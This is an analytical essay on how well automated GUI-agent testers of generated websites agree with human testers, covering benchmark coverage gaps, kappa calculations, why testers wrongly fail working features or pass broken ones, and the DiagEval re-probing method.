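Situations with several users are harder to test. *WebTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test websites, separates normal use from "constraints", such as the rule that nobody can book a meeting room that is already reserved. A single agent can check this rule by trying to book the same room twice. But some applications reject the second booking in that test and still accept both when two people click at the same moment, and finding this fault takes two coordinated browsers. Lu and colleagues also count 71 cases that involve communication, such as sending a message or an email. To confirm that a message arrived, the agent would need access to the recipient's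 account as well as the sender's.

Access control means that users can see and change only what they are entitled to. *WebGen-Bench* has 48 cases involving registration, login or permission checks. Testing whether a user can log in is easy, but a more serious fault than a failed login would be a site that lets one customer open another customer's order by changing a number in the page address. The tester that Tsai and colleagues describe couldn't attempt this test because it has no action for entering an address in the browser. Nukrai and colleagues exclude logins and any test that needs a user role the tester can't take on.

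*EvoWeb* covers unusual input and boundary cases better. Each request must contain a difficulty that a shallow implementation would get wrong, such as a tie in a ranking, a rounding rule, an empty list or invalid input, and at least one test must target it. In the link-pinning request, for example, moving up a link that is already at the top shouldn't "do anything weird". *WebTestBench* likewise tests whether an application blocks submission of a form with empty required fields and explains why.

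A feature can also pass its test and break later. Each *EvoWeb* application goes through nine follow-up requests, with 36 new tests and nine repeated ones, so most tests run only once. When Nukrai and colleagues repeated tests that an application had already passed, 5.2% no longer received a full pass. Some of those changes may come from the tester rather than the application. But if the tests that weren't repeated are similar, a few features counted as working were broken by the end.

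The pass rate is an average over test cases, so it can be high even when few applications work throughout. Fable 5 earned 89.7% of the available points on *EvoWeb*. Nukrai and colleagues also calculated a score for a user who gives up after the first imperfect result, so that all later requests count as zero. Fable 5 scored 20.8% on that measure, which was still the highest of the 14 models.

Whether the omissions make scores too high depends on how well models handle the missing parts. He and colleagues provide some evidence from *Vision2Web*, where experts wrote longer workflows that include logins, stored data and boundary cases. Its 27 full-stack sites have about 28 tests each. Claude Opus 4.5, working in the coding tool OpenHands, had these pass rates:

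| Type of test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 66.3% |
| Login and permissions | 61.8% |
| Creating, reading, updating and deleting records | 43.6% |
| Keeping track of the application's state | 43.2% |
| Files and media | 33.3% |
| All functional tests | 57.6% |

This model's score would rise without the tests of files or stored records and fall slightly without the login tests. He et al. also found that coding agents often build the common path through a feature but omit the boundary cases. Short tests mostly follow the common path too, so they are likely to miss many of these omissions.

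## How often do its verdicts match those of human testers?

In most published comparisons, a GUI-agent tester and a person reach the same verdict in 82 to 94% of cases. But one evaluator model agreed with people only 36% of the time, and an agent that matched them on about 90% of verdicts in one study matched them on about 60% in another. A 90% agreement rate can be good or mediocre, depending on how many of the features worked and how the people reached their verdicts.

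### The agreement rates

Lu and colleagues published the earliest of these audits with *WebGen-Bench*. They took the sites that three models had built with Bolt.diy, and three people independently tested them by hand. When the three disagreed about a test case, a fourth person re-examined it and decided. The agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, compared with them as follows:

| Model that built the sites | Matching verdicts | Score from the agent | Score by hand |
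|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.1% | 27.8% | 30.1% |

The agent's overall scores match those of human testers more closely than its individual verdicts do. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sites, the agent and the human testers disagreed on 9.7% of the 647 cases, or about 63. Their final scores differed by only 0.4 points because disagreements in opposite directions mostly canceled out. That is close enough for someone who only needs the total, but every disagreement would affect a developer who uses the verdicts to decide which features to repair.

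The errors canceled out less for DeepSeek-R1. The agent gave a YES to 24.7% of cases and the human testers to 28.0%, so the agent must have withheld a YES from at least 21 features that worked. DeepSeek-R1 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.1 points in the human testers' scores but by only 1.4 in the agent's. The three models rank in the same order in both sets of scores.

Later audits of other evaluator models found similar rates. He et al. had people check 250 test nodes from about 100 *Vision2Web* workflows, and the tester had judged 218 of them correctly (87.2%). Nodes in the same workflow depend on one another, so these 250 nodes provide less evidence than 250 independent tests would.

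Tsai and colleagues compared the *WebUIProof* tester with human judgments on 100 samples for each of three coding models. It matched on 86 for Claude Sonnet 4, 82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85 for a small model they had trained themselves. They also report that agreement rose from 80.0% to 84.0% to 86.7% as they raised the step budget from 5 to 10 to 15. (A rate of 86.7% is impossible on exactly 100 samples, so these are probably averages, or come from a different number of cases.)

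The 88% agreement of *VISTA*'s fixed probes is much weaker evidence. It comes from only 24 controls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96%. Guo and colleagues also chose the pass criterion after seeing how the old one had failed on those same controls, so a fresh sample would be a fairer test.

Tran and colleagues compared several evaluator models on the same applications. They took 18 applications with 1,401 substeps, the individual steps of a *Vibe Code Bench* workflow. Two reviewers from a pool of three tried every substep of each application in a browser and marked it as a pass or a fail. They didn't know which model had built the application or what the other reviewer had decided. These are the average rates at which each evaluator model agreed with the reviewers:

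| Evaluator model | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

GPT-5.2's agreement with human testers is too low to come from random guessing, so something made it systematically wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, reversing every verdict would have raised its agreement to about 64%. A team that chose it for its low price and skipped a human audit might never have noticed the problem.

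### Which way the errors go

An agreement rate combines false fails and false passes, but Nukrai and colleagues published enough detail about *EvoWeb* to separate them. They randomly sampled 300 test runs from the whole evaluation: 100 tests of new features, 100 of how a feature works with an earlier one, and 100 repeats of earlier tests. Research engineers then gave each run one final label after seeing the request, the test, and the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, but not the agent's verdict.

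| Engineers' label | Tester: NO | Tester: PARTIAL | Tester: YES | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NO** | 48 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| **PARTIAL** | 5 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| **YES** | 4 | 4 | 204 | 212 |
| **Total** | 57 | 22 | 221 | 300 |

The agent and the human testers gave the same verdict in 48 + 11 + 204 = 263 runs, or 87.7%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 84% to 91% for the true rate.

The tester gave a full pass to 204 (96%) of the 212 features that the engineers judged to be working, and to 17 (19%) of the 88 that they judged not fully working. With only 88 cases, the true share for faulty features could be anywhere from about 12 to 29%. Seven of the 17 didn't work at all, and ten worked in part. This tester was therefore about five times as likely to give a full pass to a faulty feature as to withhold one from a working feature.

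Someone reading a finished report needs the columns instead, which show how often each verdict was right. A YES was right in 204 of 221 cases (92%), a NO in 48 of 57 (84%), and a PARTIAL only half the time. A NO was less reliable than a YES even though the tester rarely failed a working feature, because the sample had so many working features that even a few false fails made up a noticeable share of the small number of NOs.

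The tester was too generous in 24 runs and too strict in 13. It gave an average score of 0.773, compared with 0.750 from the engineers. That difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.004 to +0.051) includes zero.

The tester's tendency to score higher than the engineers is clearer in tests that combine a new feature with an earlier one, where the tester averaged 0.770 and the engineers 0.720. On tests of new features alone, the tester also averaged 0.770 and the engineers 0.775. In this sample, the engineers scored combined features noticeably lower than new ones, while the tester scored them the same. One of the main findings of *EvoWeb* is that coding models do worse when features have to work together. The audit doesn't undermine that finding, and if anything the true gap is probably larger than the published one.

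Many of the mismatches involve PARTIAL, including 26 of the 37 in *EvoWeb*. Across the three coding models that Tsai and colleagues audited, 38 of the 47 mismatches were between PARTIAL and either YES or NO, and nine were between YES and NO. Mismatches involving PARTIAL are less alarming than a plain error count suggests, since each changes the score by only half a point and the right label can be debatable.

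The audit of AppEvalPilot also suggests that it errs toward false passes. Bian and colleagues had three quality-assurance specialists carry out its test cases on 49 applications built with Lovable, a commercial app-building tool. AppEvalPilot's verdicts were right 92% of the time, though the paper's conclusion gives 87% without explaining the difference. It passed 74% of cases on average, while the specialists passed 65%.

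Those numbers don't quite agree. AppEvalPilot passed nine more features in every hundred than the specialists did, so it must have wrongly passed at least nine, but an error rate of 8% allows only eight errors. Rounding could explain the difference, in which case nearly all of its errors were false passes. It would then have passed about eight of every 35 features that the specialists rejected, or 23%, which is close to the 19% in *EvoWeb*. The published averages may also weight the projects unequally, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

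### Taking out chance

Lu and colleagues report that human testers answered NO in 70.3% of cases on DeepSeek-V3's sites. A tester that answered NO to everything without opening a browser would therefore match them about 70% of the time. The agent's 94.4% agreement is much better than that, but 70% is a fairer baseline for judging its skill than zero.

Cohen's kappa makes this adjustment. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their own mix of labels but handed them out at random:

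κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

For DeepSeek-V3's sites, p_o is 0.944. The chance agreement comes from the share of cases under each label, with "start failed" as a fourth label for sites that never ran:

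| Label | Agent | People | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.035 |
| PARTIAL | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| NO | 0.739 | 0.703 | 0.520 |
| Start failed | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.002 |

The products add up to p_e = 0.559, so κ = (0.944 − 0.559) / (1 − 0.559) ≈ 0.87. For the tester that always answers NO, observed and chance agreement are both 0.703, so its kappa is 0.

The human figure in the last row, 0.062, is the share left over after adding up the published human labels. It is twice the agent's 0.031, but the two should match because whether a site starts doesn't depend on who tests it. The leftover share is also almost exactly double the agent's figure for the other two models, so it looks as though someone subtracted the failed starts twice when calculating the human NO rate. Correcting for this changes each model's kappa by less than 0.02.

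The same calculation gives the 0.72 that Nukrai and colleagues report for *EvoWeb*. A tester that always answered YES there would match the engineers on 212 of 300 runs, or 71%. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 for their current probes and −0.20 for the criterion they dropped. The dropped criterion matched people half the time, which was slightly worse than chance given the mix of labels.

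### Why the rates don't line up across benchmarks

The testers rank differently by kappa than by agreement rate. Except for the *EvoWeb* figure, I calculated the kappas below from published label shares, so they are approximate. "Best constant answer" is the highest agreement a tester could reach by giving the same verdict every time.

| Tester and applications | Agreement | Best constant answer | Kappa |
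|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's sites | 94.4% | 70% (NO) | 0.87 |
| Lu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sites | 90.3% | 59% (NO) | 0.83 |
| Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's sites | 86.1% | 58% (NO) | 0.75 |
| Nukrai and colleagues, all models | 87.7% | 71% (YES) | 0.72 |
| Bian and colleagues, AppEvalPilot | 92% | 65% (pass) | 0.81 |
| Bian and colleagues, WebVoyager with Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60% | 65% (pass) | 0.27 |

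The *EvoWeb* tester has a higher agreement rate than the one on DeepSeek-R1's sites but a lower kappa. Similarly, *WebUIProof* has modest agreement rates of 82 to 86%, but chance explains less of the agreement because its labels are spread more evenly over YES, PARTIAL and NO. Tsai and colleagues don't publish the full matrix, but their counts imply a kappa between about 0.71 and 0.79, however the mismatches are distributed.

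Agreement depends on the applications because a tester usually makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose the *EvoWeb* tester always gives a full pass to 96% of working features and 19% of the rest, and only the quality of the applications changes. Counting PARTIAL together with NO, the results would be:

| Features that fully work | Matching verdicts | Kappa | Full passes that are right |
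|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 0.60 | 55% |
| 50% | 88% | 0.77 | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.72 | 98% |

The tester is equally skilled in every row. On the weakest applications, though, almost half of its full passes would be wrong, and on the strongest hardly any would be. Kappa moves too, so it reduces the problem without removing it. (In practice the error rates would probably change as well, because a strong model's bugs tend to be harder to spot.)

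A tester that more often fails working features would show the reverse pattern, agreeing with people most on bad applications. The agent that Lu and colleagues used may be such a tester. Its agreement with people was highest on DeepSeek-V3's sites, where the fewest features worked, and lowest on DeepSeek-R1's, where the most did. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the last row of the first table in this part gives a further hint. For that row, Bian and colleagues ran the same agent, with a model of the same family and size, on applications that mostly worked.

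There it passed only 35% of the cases, while the specialists passed 65%. With an error rate of 40%, that implies about 35 false fails and five false passes per hundred cases. So it rejected more than half of the working features, and it agreed with the specialists on 60% of cases, less than the 65% it would have reached by passing every case.

If only 20% of the applications' features had worked, the agent would have matched people 78% of the time instead of 60% at those error rates. So the quality of the applications could explain a good part of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it. The instructions and test cases also differed, and either could have a large effect. The 86 to 94% agreement from 2025 doesn't apply to current applications, such as those built with TeleGen, because they pass far more of the same test cases.

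Agreement also depends on the number of labels. If *EvoWeb* had merged PARTIAL and NO into one label, agreement on the same 300 runs would have been 91.7% instead of 87.7%, because confusing the two would no longer count as a mismatch. *Vibe Code Bench* and *AppEvalPilot* use only two outcomes in their human comparisons, which makes their rates easier to achieve.

Finally, some audits check a different unit from the one the benchmark scores. Tran and colleagues measured agreement on substeps, but a workflow has about ten substeps and passes only if at least 90% of them succeed. Suppose the tester wrongly failed 13.6% of the substeps in a working application, at random. It would pass a ten-substep workflow only if it made at most one such mistake, which has probability 0.864¹⁰ + 10 × 0.136 × 0.864⁹ ≈ 0.60, so it would fail about 40% of the workflows that work. Real errors go in both directions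 and tend to cluster, so the true figure is likely to be much lower, but an audit of substeps doesn't measure it.

### How good are the human verdicts?

All of these rates are calculated as if the human verdict were correct, but people also disagree with one another. In the study by Tran and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6 to 93.6% of the substeps they had both tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best evaluator, agreed with individual reviewers on 86.0 to 87.5%, only a few points less than another person would have. An automated tester could hardly reach 100% agreement with reviewers who disagree among themselves. Guo and colleagues report a similar 92% agreement between their raters.

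We can't make this comparison with *EvoWeb*, because each run has only one human label. A second engineer might have sided with the tester in some of the 37 mismatches. Lu and colleagues had three independent labels for each case and a procedure for settling disputes, which should make their reference more dependable, but they don't say in their description of the audit how often the three labels agreed.

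A more serious problem is that the engineers who audited *EvoWeb* normally worked from the agent's own screenshots and recorded actions. They opened the application themselves only when this record was insufficient, which happened in 39 of the 300 runs. They agreed with the agent's verdict in 95.0% of the 261 runs they judged from the recording, but in only 38.5% of the 39 they inspected live. Those 39 runs contain 24 of the 37 mismatches.

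The tester agreed with the engineers on only 38.5% of the runs they inspected live, but they inspected those runs because the screenshots were unclear. A random sample of live inspections would surely show higher agreement. Still, including these hard cases makes a large difference to the reported result. If Nukrai and colleagues had discarded them, they would have reported 95% agreement.

It also raises a doubt about the other 261. An engineer opens the application only after noticing that something is missing from the recording, but some recordings are misleading without looking incomplete. The screenshots don't show that the order button is on a page the agent never opened, that a booking would disappear on a reload the agent never tried, or that a search returns the same result for every name if the agent tried only the name that matches.

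In each case, a person who reads the screenshots correctly will probably agree with the agent, and both will be wrong. This kind of audit checks how well the evaluator model interprets the evidence. It's much worse at checking whether the agent gathered the right evidence, which is half of a tester's job. Hiding the verdict from the reviewer doesn't solve this problem, and the recorded actions may reveal the verdict anyway, since an agent that clicks the same button four times has evidently detected no change.

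The engineers found navigation errors only among the 39 runs they inspected live, and none in the 261 they judged from recordings. The agent may navigate almost perfectly in ordinary cases, or navigation errors may be hard to see in its own screenshots. Nobody has re-tested a random sample of the 261 by hand, so we can't say which explanation is closer to the truth. If live inspection had changed the labels of 5% of the 261, each time from agreeing with the agent's verdict to disagreeing with it, overall agreement would fall from 87.7% to about 83%.

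Some audits, like those by Lu and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Bian and colleagues, avoid this problem by having people operate the application themselves, so they can scroll further, try another route or click again. These audits are slower, and people make their own mistakes. Human testers also share some of the agent's limits. The reviewers for *Vibe Code Bench* followed the same written steps as the agent and couldn't see the code or the browser's console. If no step called for reloading the page or signing in again, a reviewer could easily pass a site that had saved nothing.

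## Why does it fail features that work?

An agent can read every screen correctly and still fail a working feature because it looked in the wrong place. Suppose the booking site has a working cancel button on its "My trips" page, but the agent looks for it only on the order confirmation. The agent then wrongly concludes from its own failure to cancel the order that nobody can.

### What a failed run rules out

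Hong and colleagues describe the problem using a graph. The nodes are the states an application can be in, such as the home page, an open menu or a half-filled form, and the edges are the actions that lead from one state to another. A feature works if at least one valid path leads to a state with the expected result. One successful run therefore shows that the feature works, provided the agent reads the final screen correctly, but a failed run shows only that the path the agent took didn't lead there. Another path might, and even a small application has too many paths to try them all.

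So a NO means either that the application has no working path or that it has one the agent missed or botched. The record of the run often looks the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues conclude that a single failed run isn't enough to distinguish an agent error from a defect.

A failed run doesn't prove that a feature is broken, but it is still evidence. If a good tester tries the obvious route to the cancel button and nothing happens, the button is probably broken. How much a NO should count depends on how often the agent fails working features and on what share of the features work.

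### How obscure can the path be?

A cancel function would pass under a literal reading of the graph definition even if users could reach it only through a link at the bottom of the help page. Hong and colleagues require the path to fit the task's intended meaning, but they don't say how obscure the path can be.

Two of the paper's cases show the difficulty. On a portfolio site, the "Download Resume" button opens a PDF viewer, and the download starts only after a click on an icon inside the viewer. Most people would manage that. In an office application, the dashboard counts six tasks while the "All Tasks" list shows four. The agent's first run gave a verdict of NO. A later run found all six by adding up the status filters (one not started, three in progress, two completed), and the paper treats the original NO as the agent's mistake. But a list called "All Tasks" that leaves out two tasks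 looks like a defect, unless they were further down the page.

O'Reilly's *Discoverability*, a chapter from a book on interface design, argues that a feature users can't find is no different to them from one that doesn't exist. The software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, as summarized in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, treats interaction as a separate characteristic from functional suitability, which concerns whether a product's functions meet "stated and implied needs". By that division, a hard-to-find cancel button is a usability problem rather than a functional one, though anyone who asks for a cancel button presumably expects to be able to find it.

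Whether a path exists also depends on the user. In *A11yLTLNav*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) explored 31 generated websites by keyboard and confirmed 274 failures that would hinder blind and low-vision users. One failure they look for is a dialog that opens while keyboard focus stays on the page behind it. A tester that clicks with a mouse would pass this dialog, even though a person with a screen reader might never get into it.

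The definition is fair enough for a benchmark that tests only whether the code can perform the task, but it is too generous for a score meant to measure whether people can use the site. For that kind of score, a pass on the agent's fourth attempt at a route should probably count for less than a pass on the first.

### Four sources of error

Hong and colleagues sort the agent's own errors into four groups: misplaced clicks, unseen content, faulty reasoning and an unstable runtime.

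In one of their examples of a misplaced click, the agent clicked the text beside a radio button instead of the circle, so the page never applied the new size. Such misses can also come from the software that connects the model to the screen. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures caused by this software in 40 open-source GUI agents. One agent didn't click a control because something covered its center, although other parts of the control were exposed. Another chose the right spot for a "send" button, but its own transparent status window lay on top and caught the click. These were general-purpose agents, but testers depend on the same kind of software.

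A test of the upvote button on a discussion site produced a false fail because the agent never saw the content it needed. It was supposed to upvote a post in a particular community, but it stayed on the home page and never found a suitable one. A plain retry failed in the same way. When the agent was given a plan that led beyond the home page, it found a post, clicked the button, and saw the count go from 1500 to 1501. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that needed a table column called "topics", which was out of view to the side. The agent never scrolled sideways, repeatedly concluded that the page had no such column, and gave up.

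Faulty reasoning is harder to spot in the record, because the agent sees the page correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. In a falling-blocks game, one agent dropped the pieces without trying to complete a row, then failed the counter of completed lines for staying at zero, which was the correct count. AppEvalPilot's rule of assuming that its own actions succeeded probably encourages such errors.

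The runtime is unstable when the server responds slowly, a network request times out, or the page hasn't finished updating. Shao and colleagues found an agent whose software reported a key press as successful before the screen had changed, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. Retrying often fixes this, but some timing problems recur every time. In another agent, taking a screenshot closed the dropdown menu the agent had just opened, so it kept reopening the menu without end. A tester with that fault would fail every dropdown, including those that work.

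### Rejecting a different design

Sometimes the agent finds the right feature but still answers NO because the feature doesn't match the wording of the test. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025), a benchmark for automated judges of web pages, gives an example from a grading form. The test required a row for rating "Demonstration", with a label and stars. The page had a row labeled "Presentation" with a rating of 0/5. The instructions explicitly allowed equivalent features with different text. A human judge accepted the row, but a GUI agent and a model reading the code rejected it.

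The graph argument doesn't apply to this error. The agent's path reached the goal but the oracle rejected it, so more exploration wouldn't help. The human verdict is also open to dispute, because a teacher who grades both a talk and a live demonstration would want two rows, and "Presentation" would then be the wrong label.

The test can be part of the problem. Li and colleagues found that when a model writes the test plan from a vague request, it sometimes specifies details that aren't in the request, and the page then fails over a trivial difference. The *EvoWeb* rule that tests can refer only to what was requested should prevent most of these cases.

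### How often it happens

Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge-Unit to measure false fails directly. It has 502 test cases for pages generated from 105 requests. A model wrote the test cases, each with a task and an expected result. People then tried each task on the live page and found that the expected result was achievable in 279 cases and not in the other 223. In about 19 of the 223, the test was at fault rather than the page. For example, one test gave logging the user out as the expected result of scrolling through a chat.

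They ran the cases with UI-TARS-1.5, a GUI agent from ByteDance, and report a precision of 82.4% and a recall of 70.3%. "Positive" here means that the feature works, so precision is the share of its passes that were right, and recall is the share of working features that it passed. Together with the 279 and 223, these percentages imply the following counts:

| | Tester: works | Tester: broken | Total |
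|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature works** | 196 | 83 | 279 |
| **Feature is broken** | 42 | 181 | 223 |
| **Total** | 238 | 264 | 502 |

The agent failed 30% of the working features and passed 19% of the broken ones. Of its 264 NO verdicts, 83 (31%) were wrong. Models that only read the source code passed at least 90% of the working features, but they also passed far more of the broken ones than the agent did.

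That share would be much higher on applications with fewer broken features. If 90% of the features worked and the agent's error rates stayed the same, about 77% of its NOs would be on features that work.

The *EvoWeb* tester did far better, withholding a full pass from only 4% of working features. Its evaluator model is newer, and the *EvoWeb* team had removed whatever the agent couldn't operate and kept the tests to about six operations. The two teams also checked the verdicts differently, which may explain some of the gap. People tried every WebDevJudge-Unit case on the live page, whereas the *EvoWeb* engineers mostly worked from the agent's recordings, which may not show a feature that the agent never found.

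False fails also occur when the thing under test is an agent rather than a website. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits failing grades from five benchmarks for agents that operate computers and finds that 15.3% of them were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases, the benchmark's checker had rejected successful work. In the rest, the task was broken.

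A stronger evaluator model helped only a little when Hong and colleagues ran AppEvalPilot on the 502 cases. With Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator model, AppEvalPilot failed 114 of the 279 working features. With Claude Opus 4.6, at almost six times the cost, it failed 108. Most of the more expensive model's advantage came from catching more broken features (199 of 223, compared with 186). A weak model can do much worse, though. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model operating the browser without AppEvalPilot, failed 258 of the 279 working features. Its accuracy was 46.1%, barely above the 44% it would have reached by failing everything.

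Bian and colleagues found the reverse in their own audit of AppEvalPilot, where nearly all of its errors seemed to be false passes. Their audit used different applications and test cases from a different source. A tester's leniency in one audit evidently doesn't predict which way it will err in the next.

### Giving the agent more steps

If the agent fails features because it runs out of time to find them, a larger step budget should help. It did for the *WebUIProof* tester, which agreed with people more often as its budget grew. Tsai and colleagues also attributed its errors at each budget to three causes:

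| | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Error: ran out of steps | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Error: page didn't respond as expected | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Error: couldn't locate the element | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

Agreement rose by 4 points with the first five extra steps and by 2.7 with the next five. With a limit of 15 steps, no errors came from running out of steps, so raising the limit to 20 or 30 would probably add little.

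Failures to locate an element almost tripled over the same range, probably because some runs that used to end at the step limit now last long enough for the agent to get stuck on an element it can't find. This seems more likely than extra steps making the agent worse at finding buttons. Each error probably has only one recorded cause, so in those runs the larger budget only changed which cause was recorded.

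The breakdown also has no category for errors of judgment, but most of the mismatches in the separate audit by Tsai and colleagues involved PARTIAL, and many of those look more like disagreements about how much of a feature has to work than failures to find a button. The paper attributes a meaningful part of the disagreement to limited steps and trouble finding elements rather than to systematic bias in scoring. However, it doesn't report whether the remaining errors were mostly false fails or false passes, so the evidence for this explanation is thin.

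### Investigating a failure

Hong and colleagues propose DiagEval, a method that investigates every fail but doesn't recheck passes. It tries something the first run didn't, to find out whether the agent or the application was responsible for the fail.

It starts with the record of the failed run. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a condensed version and chooses a fork point, the step from which the agent should try again. The ideal fork point is the step t with the highest value of

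Prog(t) × ΔH(t)

Prog(t) measures how close the agent was to a promising continuation, and ΔH(t) measures how much a new attempt from that point should reduce uncertainty about whether the agent or the application caused the failure. Nobody can calculate either quantity from one failed run, so the model makes an informed guess at both.

One test checked the saturation control on a site for film effects. The agent had tried the slider before loading an image, and its clicks on "Choose File" hadn't opened anything. The second model attributed the failure to the agent and restarted it from the beginning, because none of its steps had achieved anything worth keeping.

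Next comes a choice of probes, which are short plans for a new attempt. There are three types:

- **another route** to the same goal, for misplaced clicks and faulty reasoning
- **a wider view**, by scrolling or opening menus, for unseen content
- **a repeat** under nearly the same conditions, for an unstable runtime

The second model drafts five probes and selects three, prioritizing those whose results should best distinguish the two explanations. For the film site, its drafts included scrolling down to see whether the upload button was partly off the screen, and hovering over the button to see whether the cursor changed. It instead selected three new routes for the agent: finding the upload button by reading the page text, looking for a sample image that needed no upload, and clicking the larger area around the button.

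The agent carries out the probes in order, and the software keeps a score p between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evidence points to a defect. It normally starts at 0.5. After each failed probe, the score becomes

p / (p + (1 − p) × γ)

where γ is the assumed chance that such a probe would fail even though the feature works. Its value is 0.6 for another route, 0.5 for a wider view and 0.4 for a repeat. A failed repeat therefore counts most heavily against the application, and a failed new route counts least, since the agent may simply have botched that too.

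In one test, on a video-editing site, the agent had to set the end of a clip by clicking on the timeline, but the upload button didn't respond, so it never got a video to edit. It scrolled to look for a sample video and found none, which raised the score from 0.50 to 0.67. It then tried the upload button from the keyboard, which also failed and raised the score to 0.83. Finally, it hovered over the button and double-clicked, but neither worked. The score rose to 0.89, and the verdict was fail.

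The process stops with a pass as soon as one probe succeeds, or with a fail once the score reaches 0.7. By that rule, the video example should have ended after the second probe. Any two failed probes take the score from 0.5 past 0.7, which would leave almost no cases for the second round of probes that Hong and colleagues also tested. They must have applied the rule more loosely than they describe it, or often started from a lower score, such as the 0.10 on the film site.

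The constants are hand-picked, and the paper warns against reading the score as a real probability. The update after a failed probe assumes that a broken feature is certain to fail every probe, which is plainly too strong because the agent can mistake a broken feature for a working one.

### Is it better than trying again?

A plain retry is much simpler, and it would work well if the agent's errors were random. AppEvalPilot with Gemini 3 Flash passed 59% of the working features on its first run. If each run were an independent draw, a second run would pass about 59% of the 114 working features that the first run failed.

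It corrected 20 of the 114 false fails (17.5%). Taking the majority verdict from three attempts corrected 16 (14.0%), and counting any success in three attempts as a pass corrected 33 (28.9%). Most false fails evidently have a cause that persists between runs, such as a menu the agent never opens. DiagEval corrected 52 (45.6%) with one round of probes and 68 (59.6%) with two.

The benefit comes mainly from the choice of probes. When the agent got an explanation of its failure and a fork point but no specific probe, it rescued 20.2% in one round and 30.7% in two, hardly more than plain retries did. On a second set of cases, from Bian and colleagues' benchmark RealDevBench, two rounds of resuming in this way rescued 43.2%, while two fresh starts rescued 46.2%. The "All Tasks" case suggests why. The agent that resumed counted the rows of the same list three times, and an agent that started afresh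 thought of the filters.

This comparison covers only features known to work, though, so the method that rescues the most isn't necessarily the best. A tester that answered YES to everything would rescue all 114. DiagEval's two rounds also turned 26 correct fails into false passes, which leaves a net gain of 42 correct verdicts. We don't know how many broken features would have passed under plain retries, which accept any success in three attempts. Even if none had, plain retries would have gained at most 33 correct verdicts. Two rounds of DiagEval are therefore still ahead, but they allow up to six probes and so had more chances to succeed. One round gained about 32, which plain retries might have matched.

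### What the extra passes cost

These are the full results with Gemini 3 Flash on WebDevJudge-Unit. Hong and colleagues report the false fails, accuracy and cost. The false passes are the 223 broken cases minus those the tester correctly failed, and the pass rates are calculated from those counts.

| | False fails | False passes | Accuracy | Measured pass rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
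| First run only | 114 | 37 | 69.9% | 40% | $0.070 |
| One round of probes | 62 | 57 | 76.1% | 55% | $0.122 |
| Two rounds | 46 | 63 | 78.3% | 59% | $0.154 |

The method is good value. Running all 502 cases cost about $35 without probes and $77 with two rounds of them, or about a dollar for each of the 42 additional correct verdicts. AppEvalPilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and no probes cost about $200 and reached only 74.1%.

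The added false passes are easier to overlook, because the paper's abstract reports recovered false fails and accuracy, which both improved. Two rounds changed 94 verdicts from fail to pass, and 26 of those changes (28%) were wrong. For a developer, having fewer false fails may not be worth the added false passes, because a false fail takes a few minutes to check but a broken feature that passes can reach customers.

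The true pass rate is 56%. The estimate was 40% from the first run, 55% with one round, and 59% with two. The 55% estimate was close only because its 62 false fails and 57 false passes almost canceled out.

The pass rate went up because only failed cases get another attempt. A retry can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so the measured rate can't go down. The 37 false passes from the first run all remained, and each new attempt on a broken feature gave the agent another chance to misread something as success. If the agent has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a broken feature on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

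How far this distorts the score depends on the application. On RealDevBench, where 338 of the 429 cases worked, the measured pass rate rose from 52% to 74% after two rounds, still below the true 79%. A weaker application would come out much too well. Suppose the tester keeps its WebDevJudge-Unit error rates, and only the share of working features changes:

| Features that work | Measured pass rate, first run only | Measured pass rate, two rounds |
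|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 39% |
| 80% | 51% | 72% |

With two rounds, the weaker application gets almost twice its true score. But the gap between the two applications widens from about 25 points to 33, closer to the true gap of 60. A benchmark that used DiagEval on every model would therefore rank them better, even though the weakest models' scores would be less accurate.

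## Why does it pass features that are broken?

An agent that orders a hotel room and then finds the order in the user's list has shown only that ordering works for one order, with one set of data, through the pages it opened. The site could still lose the order when the user reloads the page, and this test would not reveal the fault.

### How a broken feature can look fine

The examples in this table are invented. In each one, the agent carries out its test case and answers YES.

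| What the agent does and sees | What is wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a phone number, presses Save and sees "Saved" | The button shows the message but stores nothing | Leaving the profile page and opening it again |
| Searches a staff directory for "Garcia" and gets Ana Garcia | The search returns Ana Garcia for every name | Searching for a second name |
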